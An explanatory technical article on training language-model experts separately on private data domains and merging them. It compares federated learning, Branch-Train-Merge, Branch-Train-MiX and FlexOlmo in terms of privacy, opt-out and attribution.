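# Training language models on separate data domains and merging them to keep private data out of a shared training run

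## Data that cannot be pooled, and what separate training offers

Training on separate data domains is a way to build a language model from text that no single developer is allowed to collect. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers normally train one by gathering as much text as they can on their own machines. With separate training, a developer first trains a general model, called the public model, on text that anyone may use. Each organisation that holds further text then trains an addition to that model on its own computers, and the additions are combined into one larger model. The participants exchange only the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and each organisation's text stays where it was.

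A hospital, a news publisher and a company that hosts software code would each gain from a model that knows medicine, current affairs and programming, but none of them holds enough text to build one alone. Each also has a reason not to share its text. Medical privacy law covers the hospital's records, the publisher makes its money by selling access to its archive, and the code host's files belong to its customers. All three are data owners, meaning that they hold data and decide who may use it and how. Each owner's text is a domain, a body of text that training treats as one unit. A dataset that its owner will not share, or is not allowed to, is a closed set.

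### Three kinds of restriction

The hospital is restricted in where it can send its data. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists the reasons why organisations in regulated industries cannot share text: the American health privacy law HIPAA, the European data protection regulation GDPR, laws that keep data inside a country, and intellectual property. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used intensive care records that experts at three American health systems had already converted to a common format. It notes that concerns about governance, privacy and security may still prevent hospitals from putting such records in one place.

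The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space shows how strict such a rule can be. From 26 March 2029, anyone with a permit to reuse patient records will be able to work on them only inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs every access, and a public body will check each download to ensure that it contains only non-personal data. The information site *European Health Data Space (EHDS)* lists training algorithms among the permitted purposes. The regulation's article on secure environments does not mention trained models, so whether a developer may download the finished weights depends on whether the law treats them as personal data.

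Other data can be shared, but only for certain purposes or with certain people. A licence may forbid commercial use. A company's coding assistant should draw on a private repository only for engineers who have access to it. Shi and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which helps a researcher build a filter but is unsuitable for a chatbot used by the general public. Permission can also expire or change. Reddit restricted the use of its posts in 2023, after researchers had downloaded them freely for years. A European health data permit lasts at most ten years and may be extended once.

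Keeping data on the owner's premises does not enforce this second kind of restriction, which limits how the data may be used. The non-profit KEI (2026) notes that the European health data law prohibits using patient records for advertising. Using a model to target advertisements would break the spirit of that rule even if a hospital had trained the model on its own premises. The owner therefore needs a way to switch the data's contribution on for one user and off for another.

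The last kind of restriction applies to text whose source is unknown or whose author must be credited. Programmers copy code from project to project, and the licence notice often gets lost. The MIT licence, a common open-source licence, lets anyone reuse code as long as the copyright notice is included, which is easy when copying a file but much harder when a model writes something similar. Web text has the same problem in a milder form. Shi and colleagues had to run a classifier over crawled web pages to find news articles for their experiments. Text like this has no owner's premises to stay on and needs a record of sources that survives training.

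### Why ordinary training makes the choice of data hard to reverse

In pretraining, the main phase of training, developers cut text into tokens (words or parts of words) and feed the model batches of them. At each step the model predicts every next token, and the training program measures the error and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Shi and colleagues trained their public model on a trillion tokens in batches of four million, or about 250,000 steps. Each step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier batches, so by the end no weight belongs to any one document, and developers have no separate set of weights to delete when a document's owner objects.

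The developer therefore decides once, before training, which sources go in. In *A New Kind of AI Model Lets Data Owners Take Control*, beSpacific's excerpt from a Wired article, Ai2's chief executive Ali Farhadi says that "your data is either in or out" and that the only way to reverse the choice is another multi-million-dollar training run. Ai2's newsletter (2025) quotes Wired's writer Will Knight, who compared removing data from a trained model to trying "to recover the eggs from a finished cake". Researchers work on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but Shi and colleagues describe the ability to remove data after training as limited.

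An owner could avoid the problem by working alone. The hospital could download a public model and train it further on its own records, which is called continued pretraining. This would give it a better medical model, but the hospital, the publisher and the code host would not benefit from each other's data. To share the benefit without sharing the text, the three need a model that can be separated into parts.

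### Transformers, experts and routers

Almost all current language models are transformers, and their structure suggests where to divide them. A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In the public model of Shi and colleagues, the list has 4,096 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, each with two main parts.

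The attention part moves information between tokens. In "the nurse stopped the drug because it made her patient dizzy", attention lets the numbers for "it" take in information from "drug". The feedforward part then processes each token's numbers separately. It usually holds most of a layer's weights, often about two thirds, and much of a model's knowledge about particular subjects seems to be stored there.

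A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feedforward part of a layer with several, called experts, and adds a small component called a router. For each token the router gives every expert a score, keeps the few highest, and turns the scores into weights that say how much each expert counts. With two experts active, the output of the layer is

y = g₁·M₁(x) + g₂·M₂(x)

where x is the list of numbers for the token, M₁(x) and M₂(x) are what the two experts make of it, and g₁ and g₂ are the router's weights. Suppose a token scores 2 for a medical expert, 1 for a news expert and −1 for a code expert. The code expert drops out, and the usual conversion (the softmax function, which turns scores into positive fractions that add up to one) gives the medical expert a weight of about 0.73 and the news expert 0.27. The router itself can be very simple. In the model of Shi and colleagues it is a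 table with one row of numbers per expert, and the score is the match between that row and x.

This design was originally meant to save computation. According to *MixtureKit* (2025), a 2017 paper revived the older idea of expert mixtures by letting only a few experts process each input, so that a model could grow without a matching increase in computation per input. Mixtral, an open model from 2024, has eight experts and uses two per token. In such a model, the developer trains all the experts and the router together on one pooled corpus, and no expert corresponds to a particular source. Separate training uses the same structure for a different purpose, and each expert is a part of a model, or a whole model, that one owner has trained on one domain.

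### Three ways of merging

Merging means joining separately trained models or experts into one, and there are broadly three ways to do it. The one that takes the least compute is to average the weights, so that each number in the merged model is the average of the numbers in the same position in the separate models. The result is the same size as a single model and takes the same compute to run. Averaging works only under certain conditions, as *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) showed with two small networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. Their average performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full dataset than either network alone. For this reason every owner in a separate-training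 scheme starts from the same public model.

Averaging the outputs is less delicate, because the models' internals don't have to be compatible. Each model predicts probabilities for the next token, and the system takes a weighted average of them. Removing a model is easy, but every token requires running several complete models. The remaining method is routing, which keeps the experts side by side in one model and uses a router to choose among them for each token or question. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a few dozen methods with a focus on this adaptive choice, whereas weight averaging usually fixes one combination for every input.

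A router has to learn which expert suits which text, and the obvious way to train it is on text from all the domains at once. *FPMoE* (2026), a system for writing code in functional programming languages, takes this approach. Its developers first train three models on one programming language each, turn their feedforward parts into experts, and then train the assembled model on the combined corpus. This is sensible for public code, but a hospital would have to add its private data to a pooled dataset at the last step. Yadav and colleagues therefore sort methods by whether the experts' training data can remain private, and note that when the data must be shared, the only remaining benefit is reusing the computation already spent on the experts. Shi and colleagues built FlexOlmo so that experts and router can be combined without joint training on pooled data.

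### Federated learning, the older answer

Separate training was not the first attempt to learn from data that stays put. McMahan and colleagues, working at Google, introduced federated learning for text and photos on mobile phones. A central server holds the current model and the participants, called clients, hold the data. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
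2. Each of these clients trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each sends its changed weights back to the server.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to the amount of data it has, and the average becomes the current model for the next round.

The new model's weights are w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + …, where w₁ is the first client's weights, n₁ is its number of examples and n is the total number of examples across all clients. Weighting the three health systems that Burkhart and colleagues studied by their 22,000, 65,756 and 34,495 hospital stays would give them about 18, 54 and 28 per cent of the total weight.

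More rounds of averaging improved federated training in the hospital study. Burkhart and colleagues trained models to predict the next event in a patient's stay, such as a laboratory result or a transfer, then tested how well the models' internal representations predicted twelve outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unusually, they could also pool the data for comparison. Pooled training scored an average of 0.800. Federated training scored 0.767 when the server averaged only once, at the end, 0.779 with five rounds and 0.781 with ten; fifty rounds brought no further gain. Models that each system trained on its own data alone scored 0.787. Federation therefore did not help when local data was plentiful, but it did help hospitals with few records, up to roughly 3,000 training examples.

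The 0.767 result counts against separate training. It comes from averaging the models once at the end, the simplest way to train separately and merge afterwards, and it was worse than training alone without merging. I would not generalize directly from this result, because the models were small (77 million weights) and started from random weights rather than a capable public model, and because weight averaging is the crudest way to merge.

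 It does show that the method of joining has to do a good deal of work.

Federated learning has found little use in training large language models, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a loss of quality and the overhead of keeping participants synchronised. The loss of quality is often modest. In *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR* (2026), a federated speech recogniser got about 22 per cent of words wrong after 100 rounds, against 20.1 per cent with pooled training. But plain averaging can fail badly. *FedMIX-P* (2026) reports pretraining runs with 20 clients and 100 rounds for a model of 350 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Plain averaging ended with a prediction error (validation loss) of 5.354, compared with 3.228 for the paper's own method.

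Synchronising a larger model takes more network traffic. Fine-tuning a model of three billion weights with standard federated averaging takes 742 megabytes per round, according to *FedSRD* (2025), whose compression method cuts this to 74 megabytes. DiLoCo lets each participant take many training steps between synchronisations, but it still needs those synchronisations to succeed. Ignoring a failed one risks making the training unstable, according to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026). Owners who train experts separately don't need to synchronise during training. The hospital can train in March and the publisher in September, and each sends its weights once.

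The more important difference is that separate training can let a data owner opt out, which means withdrawing its dataset's contribution from the model. Suppose the hospital leaves a federation after ten rounds. The publisher's second round started from an average that already included the hospital's first contribution, and every later round built on that mixture, so subtracting the hospital's last contribution leaves the earlier ones in place. If an expert was instead trained only on its owner's data, and that data shaped nothing else in the model, removing the expert removes the data's entire contribution.

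Some designs combine the two approaches. In *Specialized federated learning using a mixture of experts*, Listo Zec, Mogren and colleagues (2020) give each client a shared federated model and a private specialist, with a local gate that weights the two for each input. The specialist never leaves the client, and a client can keep its sensitive data out of the shared model entirely. No one else then benefits from that data, and this shared benefit is what the hospital, the publisher and the code host were hoping for.

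### Three questions for every system

The restrictions lead to three questions.

The data has to stay with its owner at every stage, including when the experts are joined and during any later tuning of the router. Even then, the weights leave the owner's premises, and they can sometimes reveal parts of the text they were trained on.

The strict standard for removing data's influence is that the resulting model should be the same as one never trained on that data. Deleting the expert trained on the data meets this standard only if the data did not affect the router or the other experts.

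Attribution means identifying which data, and so which owner, an output came from. A router's weights show which experts processed a token, but the fact that the medical expert was active does not prove that a sentence came from the hospital's records, since the public model may have learned the same fact from the web.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Federated learning leaves the data where it is held but mixes the contributions so that they are hard to separate. The European health data law has a similar gap, since patients may opt out at any time but their records can still be used under permits granted before they opted out. A developer who collects everyone's text and trains one isolated expert per source could remove any expert on request. The publisher might accept that arrangement under a licence, but the hospital could not, because its records would already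 have left its premises.

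## Branch-Train-Merge: a general corpus first, separate domains later

Separate training began as a way to save on computing. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, wanted to train large language models without a supercomputer. In ordinary training, a developer spreads one model over many graphics processors, which exchange their updates at every step. Li and colleagues instead trained several models on different kinds of text and let no updates pass between them. One team held all the text, and privacy played no part in the design, but the steps suit data owners well:

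1. Train a seed model on general text.
2. Copy the seed model once for each domain ("branch").
3. Train each copy on its own domain only.
4. Add the trained copies to a collection, and combine them when someone uses the model, by averaging either their outputs or their weights ("merge").

The seed model corresponds to the public model, and each expert is a complete language model that shares no weights with the others. The paper's scores are now outdated. The largest experts had 1.3 billion weights, while OPT, an open model from the same year, had up to 175 billion.

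### Averaging the experts' outputs

To combine the experts' predictions, the system gives each expert a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the text so far:

wⱼ = aⱼLⱼ / (a₁L₁ + a₂L₂ + … + aₙLₙ)

Here Lⱼ is the probability that expert j assigned to the text so far, and aⱼ is the expert's prior, its weight before any text arrives. The formula uses Bayes' rule to estimate which domain the text belongs to. If the experts assign probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to a possible next token, the merged probability is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

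Suppose a text begins "The patient", and the experts of the hospital, the publisher and the code host gave those words probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. With equal priors, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If they now give the word "was" probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the merged probability is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.275. After that word, the weights shift to about 0.73, 0.09 and 0.18, because the hospital's expert gave it the highest probability. If the hospital had withdrawn beforehand, the other two experts would have had weights of 0.5 each without any retraining, and the probability of "was" would have been 0.15.

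Li and colleagues estimated the priors from 100 sample passages of the kind of text they would test on, rather than setting them equal. This assumes that such a sample exists.

The Branch-Train-Merge paper compares models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. A model with a perplexity of 15 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The tests covered the eight domains that the experts had trained on and eight others. At the largest size, the experts together reached 14.6, compared with 16.3 for one ordinary model trained on all eight training domains with the same amount of computation. DEMix, an earlier design that gives each domain its own feedforward layers but shares the rest of the model, reached 15.6.

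The comparison favours the experts somewhat, since together they have 10.4 billion weights and take far more compute to run than one model of 1.3 billion. But size does not explain the gain, because eight copies trained on random slices of the same data reached only 18.9, worse than the single model. The experts were useful because each had specialised in text from one source, and data owners' text is already divided by source.

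In a larger trial with 64 domains, the experts took 2,565 GPU-hours to train and performed about as well as an ordinary model that took 6,144. Running only the eight most relevant experts for a given text barely reduced performance.

### How much general training, and on what text

Li and colleagues kept the total computation fixed and varied the share used to train the seed model. The best share was about 40 to 60 per cent, but anything between 20 and 80 per cent gave similar results, and even 10 per cent was much better than none. Skipping the seed phase did the most harm on text outside every owner's collection, where perplexity at the largest model size rose from 16.3 to 17.8. On the experts' own domains it rose only from 13.0 to 13.3.

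These main results are limited as evidence about restricted data, because the seed model had trained on pooled text from all eight domains. A hospital in that scheme would have handed over its records at the start. In a smaller, more relevant experiment, Li and colleagues tried different seed corpora, using models of 125 million weights and giving half of the computation to the seed phase. They also measured how much worse the collection predicted a training domain after they removed that domain's expert.

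| Seed corpus | Perplexity, all 16 domains | Average rise on a training domain after removing its expert |
|---|---|---|
| All eight training domains, pooled | 20.0 | 9.4 |
| Wikipedia | 20.5 | 11.9 |
| C4 (a crawl of the web) | 20.7 | 11.8 |
| StackOverflow (programming questions) | 21.5 | 12.7 |
| JavaScript code | 22.0 | 13.6 |
| No experts: one model trained on all eight domains | 22.7 | – |

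Starting from Wikipedia instead of the pooled domains raised perplexity by half a point, but the result was still 2.2 points better than the single model trained on everything. Even a seed model trained only on JavaScript was good enough. These results are the main early evidence that a developer can train on a general corpus first and let the owners of restricted data add their parts later. They come from one small model size, and the comparison again favored the experts because eight models ran at once.

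The last column matters for opting out because removing an expert did the least damage when the seed model had already seen the domain, which suggests that some of the domain's influence remained. Li and colleagues therefore guarantee erasure only for domains absent from the seed corpus, and they add that the practical effect may depend on how much domains overlap. A web crawl can easily contain copies of a publisher's articles, so the publisher would need to check the seed corpus before relying on this guarantee.

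The 64-domain trial has a further problem because Li and colleagues saved time by starting later experts from weighted averages of earlier ones. If the hospital's expert had gone into such an average, removing it later would leave traces of the records in every expert descended from it, much as in federated learning. An opt-out therefore fully removes an owner's data only if no one else builds on their expert.

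### Why copies that drift apart average badly

Averaging the experts' weights gives a model that takes less compute to run than averaging their outputs, but its performance depends much more on how the experts are weighted. On the eight training domains, at the largest size, a plain average of the weights had a perplexity of 18.0, compared with 14.2 for the ordinary model. Weighting the average by each expert's relevance to the text lowered the perplexity to 13.4, close to the 13.0 of output averaging.

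Without a seed phase, weight averaging failed and perplexity rose into the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random weights. Starting from shared random weights had been enough for the small networks of McMahan and colleagues. Li and colleagues got the best results from weight averaging when the seed phase took about 60 to 70 per cent of the computation, a larger share than output averaging needed.

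Averaging two trained models gives the midpoint of the straight line between their weights. If the prediction error stays low along the whole line, researchers call the models linearly mode-connected, and averaging them is safe. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that for independently trained networks there is often a severe barrier of high error at the midpoint, and that models usually avoid it by sharing the early part of their training or by having their internal units rearranged to match.

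Rearranging helps because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose one network's first unit responds to drug names and its second to dates, while another network has them the other way round. Both networks work equally well, but averaging them produces two units that each respond half to drug names and half to dates, so the merged network can no longer tell the two apart. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes methods that look for a reordering that brings two networks' weights closer together. Copies of one seed model don't need reordering at first because they start with the same arrangement.

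The experts can still drift apart as they train, and an owner may not be able to prevent this by keeping training short. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) found that longer training did not necessarily make models harder to connect, while the training domain had a large effect. A hospital whose notes are unlike ordinary prose may therefore produce an expert that averages badly with the others even after brief training.

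### Domains found by clustering

Branch-Train-Merge needs each document to be labeled by source, and web crawls often lack such labels. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels with clusters in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*. Their method, c-BTM, turns each document into a list of numbers based on its words, groups similar documents into clusters of equal size, and trains one expert per cluster, each starting from a copy of OPT.

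When the model is in use, c-BTM weights each expert by how close the current text is to the centre of the expert's cluster. The weight is proportional to exp(−d²/T), where d is the distance and T sets how sharply the weights fall off. With the usual T of 0.1, an expert whose squared distance is 0.1 greater than another's gets about 37 per cent of the other's weight. The system can compute the weights before running any expert and without a sample of the text to come.

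Gururangan and colleagues trained on up to 168 billion tokens of web text or academic papers. With 168 billion tokens, 16 clusters worked best, because with many more, each expert had too little data to learn from. Sixteen experts of 1.3 billion weights each, with four active at a time, predicted web text as well as a single 6.7-billion-weight model that took 3.5 times as much computation to train. Grouping documents by cluster also worked as well as grouping them by their true source.

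Clusters don't suit data owners, though, because the hospital's notes and the publisher's health pages could end up in the same cluster, and whoever trains that expert needs both sets of text in one place. Removing the expert would then remove a topic from the model rather than one owner's data. Equal cluster sizes are also a problem, since unequal clusters gave much worse results and real owners' collections differ greatly in size. The weighting by distance is easier to adopt, because a hospital could calculate the centre of its own collection locally and send those few numbers with its expert.

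### Branch-Train-MiX and the return to pooled data

A collection of complete models is hard to develop further, because developers usually finish a language model by training it to follow instructions and then on human feedback, and both steps are designed for a single model. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) therefore joined the experts into one mixture-of-experts model in *Branch-Train-MiX*. They first trained three copies of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, one each on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia.

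Specialised training raised the mathematics expert's score on a test of school arithmetic from 14.7 to 39.5, but lowered its score on trivia questions from 58.5 to 37.1. The team kept the original Llama 2 as a fourth expert to preserve its general knowledge. In every layer, they placed the four experts' feedforward parts side by side and added a router that chooses two of them for each token. They averaged all the other parts, including attention.

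At this point the router was untrained, and no one had tested whether the averaged parts worked together. Sukhbaatar and colleagues solved both problems by training the assembled model on another 80 billion tokens, drawn from all the experts' datasets and from Llama 2's original training data.

This last step ends data separation. As with FPMoE, the hospital would have to add its records to a pooled dataset, and deleting its expert later would not remove the records' influence on the router and the shared attention weights.

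The step improved the model, which had an average benchmark score of 47.9, against 44.5 for a single model trained on the same data and 43.4 for a version of Branch-Train-Merge that used the same experts without joint training. Branch-Train-Merge had beaten pooled training in 2022 but did worse than it here. The comparison is not quite even, because Branch-Train-Merge had no equivalent of the extra 80 billion tokens, but its worst results suggest a different cause. It scored 26.9 on factual knowledge, while the unmodified Llama 2, one of its four experts, scored 37.4. This version chose experts by comparing the words in a prompt with the words in each expert's training data, and it probably often chose the wrong ones.

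In shorter joint training runs of 10 billion tokens, freezing the experts so that only the router and the shared parts could change made almost no difference, with an average of 34.7 frozen and 34.6 unfrozen. The experts had evidently learned their domains already, and joint training only had to fit the shared parts and the router around them. A scheme for data owners has to do this fitting without pooled text. To do so, FlexOlmo keeps the public model frozen while each owner trains.

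The routing records were also a poor guide to which sources the model drew on. Without a penalty that forces the router to spread its choices across experts, the model relied on the mathematics expert for nearly all tasks and hardly used the code expert. With the penalty, the code expert was the most active on both code and mathematics. An owner paid in proportion to use would have received very different sums from these two versions of the same model.

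### What theory guarantees about fixed experts

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) study the mathematical side of whether a combination of fixed experts can match one model trained on all the data in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*. They mention that privacy rules and publishers' paywalls may make models trained by data owners the only way to reach some text.

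The setup has one trained expert per dataset, and the experts stay fixed. The error of expert k, written εₖ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its dataset and the expert, which measures how far the expert's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero for a perfect match. A gate, a small network that acts as a router, reads a complete text and assigns each expert a weight. The weights add up to one, and the merged probability of the text is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The merged probabilities of all possible texts must also add up to one. Because the mixture of domains that users will bring is unknown, the aim is a gate that performs as well as possible on the worst mixture.

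Cortes and colleagues prove that such a gate exists and that its error on any mixture of p sources is at most

log(e^ε₁ + e^ε₂ + … + e^εₚ) − overlap − diversity

Overlap measures how unclear it is which expert a text belongs to. Diversity, formally the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the sources in the mixture differ. If three sources have nothing in common and each expert has an error of 0.1, the first term is 0.1 + log 3, or about 1.2, and overlap is zero. If users' text comes equally from all three sources, diversity is log 3, about 1.1, and the bound falls to 0.1, so the merged model is as good as its experts. If all the text comes from one source, diversity is zero and the bound stays at 1.2. The extra 1.1 comes from not knowing the domain in advance. It applies once to a complete text, so it adds very little per token.

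For some mathematically simple families of models, which the paper calls linear, fixed experts match pooled training exactly because the best model for the pooled data is the weighted average of the best models for each source. Transformers are not in these families.

The argument that fixed experts can beat pooled training is weaker. It starts from the identity that a model's average error on the separate sources equals its error on their mixture plus diversity. Cortes and colleagues treat diversity as the penalty a pooled model incurs from interference between its sources, but the identity holds for every model, including the gated one. To claim an advantage for the gated model, they compare its error on the mixture with the pooled model's error on the separate sources, which is a different quantity. Their theorem on pooled training is similarly limited. It gives a lower bound on the pooled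 model's error, equal to the experts' average error minus diversity. In the example this bound is 0.1 − 1.1 = −1, which is uninformative because error is never negative.

The paper acknowledges that fixed experts will not always perform best. For example, if one expert is trained on text about cats and another on text about dogs, neither sees articles that compare the two. A model trained on pooled data that includes such articles would do better.

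In an artificial task, one domain consisted of sequences that count up and the other of sequences that count down. The gated model beat pooled models on every mixture of the two, and on fairly even mixtures it also beat models trained on the exact mixture used in the test. But the networks were tiny, with a single layer. The direction of counting is clear from any two successive numbers, so a more capable pooled model should be able to learn both rules.

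With Wikipedia, source code and educational web pages, the gated model had an average error of 4.994 per token, compared with 5.133 for a pooled model of about the same size (20 million weights). With experts of 1.6 billion weights each, the figures were 4.734 and 4.829, or perplexities of about 114 and 125. The largest models of Li and colleagues reached a perplexity of about 15 on other text. The large models in the 1.6-billion-weight comparison had probably trained on far too little data, so the result is weak evidence of how models trained on enough data would compare.

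Cortes and colleagues also trained the gate on all the datasets together. This is a milder form of the problem with Branch-Train-MiX, since the gate in the smaller test had only about 290,000 weights, but the owners would still have to pool their text. By the paper's own definitions, skipping this step would sacrifice little accuracy. A gate that always weights three experts equally needs no training, and it gives any text at least a third of the probability that the best expert gives it. No gate can do better than the best expert, so training the gate can raise the log-probability of a text by at most log 3. That is less than 0.01 per token for the 128-token texts in the smaller test, where the gap between the gated and pooled models was 0.14.

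Averaging the experts' probabilities for complete texts with equal weights gives the same token-by-token predictions as the Branch-Train-Merge formula with equal priors. Branch-Train-Merge can therefore merge experts with nearly the same guarantee and without asking any owner for text, provided that every expert is run on every token.

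## FlexOlmo: how experts are trained apart and joined

Shi and colleagues released FlexOlmo in July 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. Like Branch-Train-MiX, it joins the experts into a single mixture-of-experts model, but it does so without pooled text. Each data owner fits its expert to the model's shared parts while training that expert. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the Danish Foundation Models project has since built its own architecture for Danish on FlexOlmo.

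### The two-expert model that each owner trains

The public model has 7 billion weights, and training it on a trillion tokens of general web text took 512 H100 graphics processors three days. Each owner downloads it and then works alone:

1. In every layer, copy the feedforward part, so that the layer holds two identical experts. One is the public expert and the other will become the owner's.
2. Add a router with two rows of numbers, one per expert.
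3. Freeze the public expert, its router row, the attention parts and everything else that came with the public model, so that training cannot change them.
4. Train the owner's expert and the owner's router row on the owner's text for 50 billion tokens, by ordinary next-token prediction.

In the configuration that Shi and colleagues released, each expert has 4.3 billion weights. The feedforward part in each of the 32 layers consists of three tables of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers, or 135 million weights. The hospital would be training more than half as many weights as the whole public model has. At the speed of the original training run, training the public model on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 GPU-hours. The two-expert version would need somewhat more because every token can pass through both experts.

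When training begins, the owner's expert is an exact copy of the public one. If the router's two weights add up to one, the model's output is therefore the same as the public model's, however the weight is split between the two experts. Training starts from this working model and changes it only where that helps it predict the owner's text.

### Why experts that never met can work together

The simpler approach lets each owner train a whole copy of the public model, as in Branch-Train-Merge. Shi and colleagues found that such experts drift too far from each other and from the public model to merge well. In a test with four experts, leaving out the two-expert training cut the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

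Freezing the attention parts gives all the experts a common format. Each expert outputs a list of numbers that the next layer's attention part processes. If each owner could retrain attention, the same position in that list might represent different things in the hospital's copy and the publisher's, and neither copy could use the other's output. With attention frozen, both owners have to train experts whose output works with the public model's attention. The merged model also needs only one copy of the attention parts, whereas Branch-Train-MiX had to average several different versions.

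The frozen public expert also affects what each owner's expert learns. During the hospital's training, the layer's output is a weighted sum of the two experts' outputs, and only the hospital's expert can change. The public expert already does well on ordinary English, so it leaves little error for the hospital's expert to correct there, but it leaves a lot on phrases like "pt denies CP, SOB". The hospital's expert thus learns to supply what the public expert lacks, and the publisher's expert does the same for news. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later system built on FlexOlmo, describes the public model as the anchor for every owner's routing. The paper tests each expert together with the public one, because that is how it was trained and how people will use it.

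This coordination is indirect, however. The hospital's expert and the publisher's expert never share a layer until they are merged. If the router picks both for one token, the layer adds two outputs that were never combined in training. From the second layer on, the hospital's expert may also receive input that the publisher's expert has already altered. Shi and colleagues argue that experts which fit the same public model will fit each other "by extension". They offer no proof and support the claim with the merged model's performance.

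Freezing so much also limits what an owner can teach the model. The hospital can change what happens to each token after attention, but not how attention connects a drug to a symptom three lines earlier. This seems acceptable when training on more raw text. However, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that the same freezing made the experts significantly worse when used for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems.

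### The layer equation and the router matrix

For a token whose numbers are x, the equation for a two-expert layer extends to the public expert, M₀, and the owners' experts, M₁ to Mₙ:

y = g₀·M₀(x) + g₁·M₁(x) + … + gₙ·Mₙ(x)

where gᵢ is zero for every expert outside the k with the highest scores and otherwise comes from the softmax of the scores. The scores are

r(x) = W·x

and W is the router matrix, a table with one row per expert:

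| Row of W | Belongs to | Who trains it |
|---|---|---|
| r₀ | Public expert | Nobody (frozen while owners train) |
| r₁ | First owner's expert | First owner |
| … | … | … |
| rₙ | Last owner's expert | Last owner |

Each row has 4,096 numbers, as many as x. To get an expert's score, the router multiplies each number in the expert's row by the number in the same position in x and adds up the results. Each of the 32 layers has its own router, so an expert has 32 rows.

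The score for the hospital depends only on x and the hospital's row, so the router can be trained in pieces. Each owner trains its row beside the frozen public row. Whoever assembles the model keeps one copy of the public model, places the owners' feedforward experts next to the public one in each layer, and merges the routers by stacking their rows in the same order as the experts. A new owner can join later by adding an expert and its rows.

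The full model in the paper has eight experts and 37 billion weights, and it uses four experts, or about 20 billion weights, per token. The downloadable version has seven experts and 33 billion weights, and it uses five experts per token by default. Pirchert and colleagues note that the missing expert, trained on educational text, is not publicly available.

### Starting a row from the owner's documents

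When Shi and colleagues started each row from random numbers, as is usual for router weights, different owners ended up with very similar rows. A router with nearly identical rows cannot distinguish between the experts.

They start each row from the owner's documents instead. An embedder is a model that turns a whole document into one list of numbers, so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. The team took 1,000 documents from each source, ran them through an existing embedder called GritLM-7B, and averaged the results:

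rᵢ = (E(d₁) + E(d₂) + … + E(dₘ)) / m

Here E(d) is the embedding of document d, and m is 1,000. If embeddings had only three numbers and the hospital had two documents, with embeddings (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), its row would start at their average, (0.7, 0.2, 0.2). Training then adjusts the row along with the expert. The formula has no index for the layer, so presumably all 32 of an owner's rows start from the same average and become different during training.

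Starting each owner's router row from an average of GritLM's embeddings gave an average score of 46.7, against 43.5 when the row started from an average of the public model's own internal numbers. This is a little surprising, because the router multiplies the row by the public model's internal numbers. Both lists have 4,096 numbers, but the 500th number in GritLM's need not mean anything like the 500th in the public model's. GritLM's averages probably work better because they differ more clearly between domains, so each owner's row starts in a different place and stays distinct, even if its numbers only become meaningful for the public model through training.

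### Why the owners' scores carry a negative bias

During the hospital's training, its row is compared only with the public row. It might come to score clipped, abbreviated writing highly, because such writing is common in medical notes and rare on web pages. This would separate the notes from web text, so nothing in the hospital's training would correct it. After the merge, the row might also score highly on code comments or sports results and draw tokens away from the experts trained on those subjects.

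To make the rows more selective, Shi and colleagues add a negative number bᵢ, the bias, to each owner's score. The owner's expert beats the public one only if

rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r₀·x

and so it has to win by a margin. Appendix D of the paper treats this as a classification problem. Many different rows can tell hospital text from public text, and most of them draw the boundary too generously. The bias moves the boundary closer to the hospital's own text, so that a narrower selection of tokens trains its expert. The intended result is a row that separates hospital text from everything else, including the text of owners it has never encountered.

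Appendix D gives neither a value for the bias nor a rule for choosing one, and the published software does not supply a value either. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, builds FlexOlmo's router with the bias switched off. FlexOlmo is based on the OLMo-core library, where this type of router does not support a bias, according to a comment in *Source code for olmo_core.nn.moe.router*. (The library has an optional "score bias", but it is for spreading tokens evenly over the experts.) The released model apparently runs without the bias, which would fit the appendix's account of it as something that shapes training. Anyone rebuilding the method would have to find a suitable value by experiment.

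The reasoning in the appendix also has gaps. A classifier normally learns from examples of both classes, but the hospital trains only on hospital text, so its row is never trained on the web pages it should reject. Training could also cancel much of the bias by enlarging the numbers in the row, since doubling them doubles the score but leaves the margin unchanged. The measured benefit is small. Removing the bias lowered the average score from 46.7 to 45.8, and the team did not repeat its training runs to see how much such scores vary by chance.

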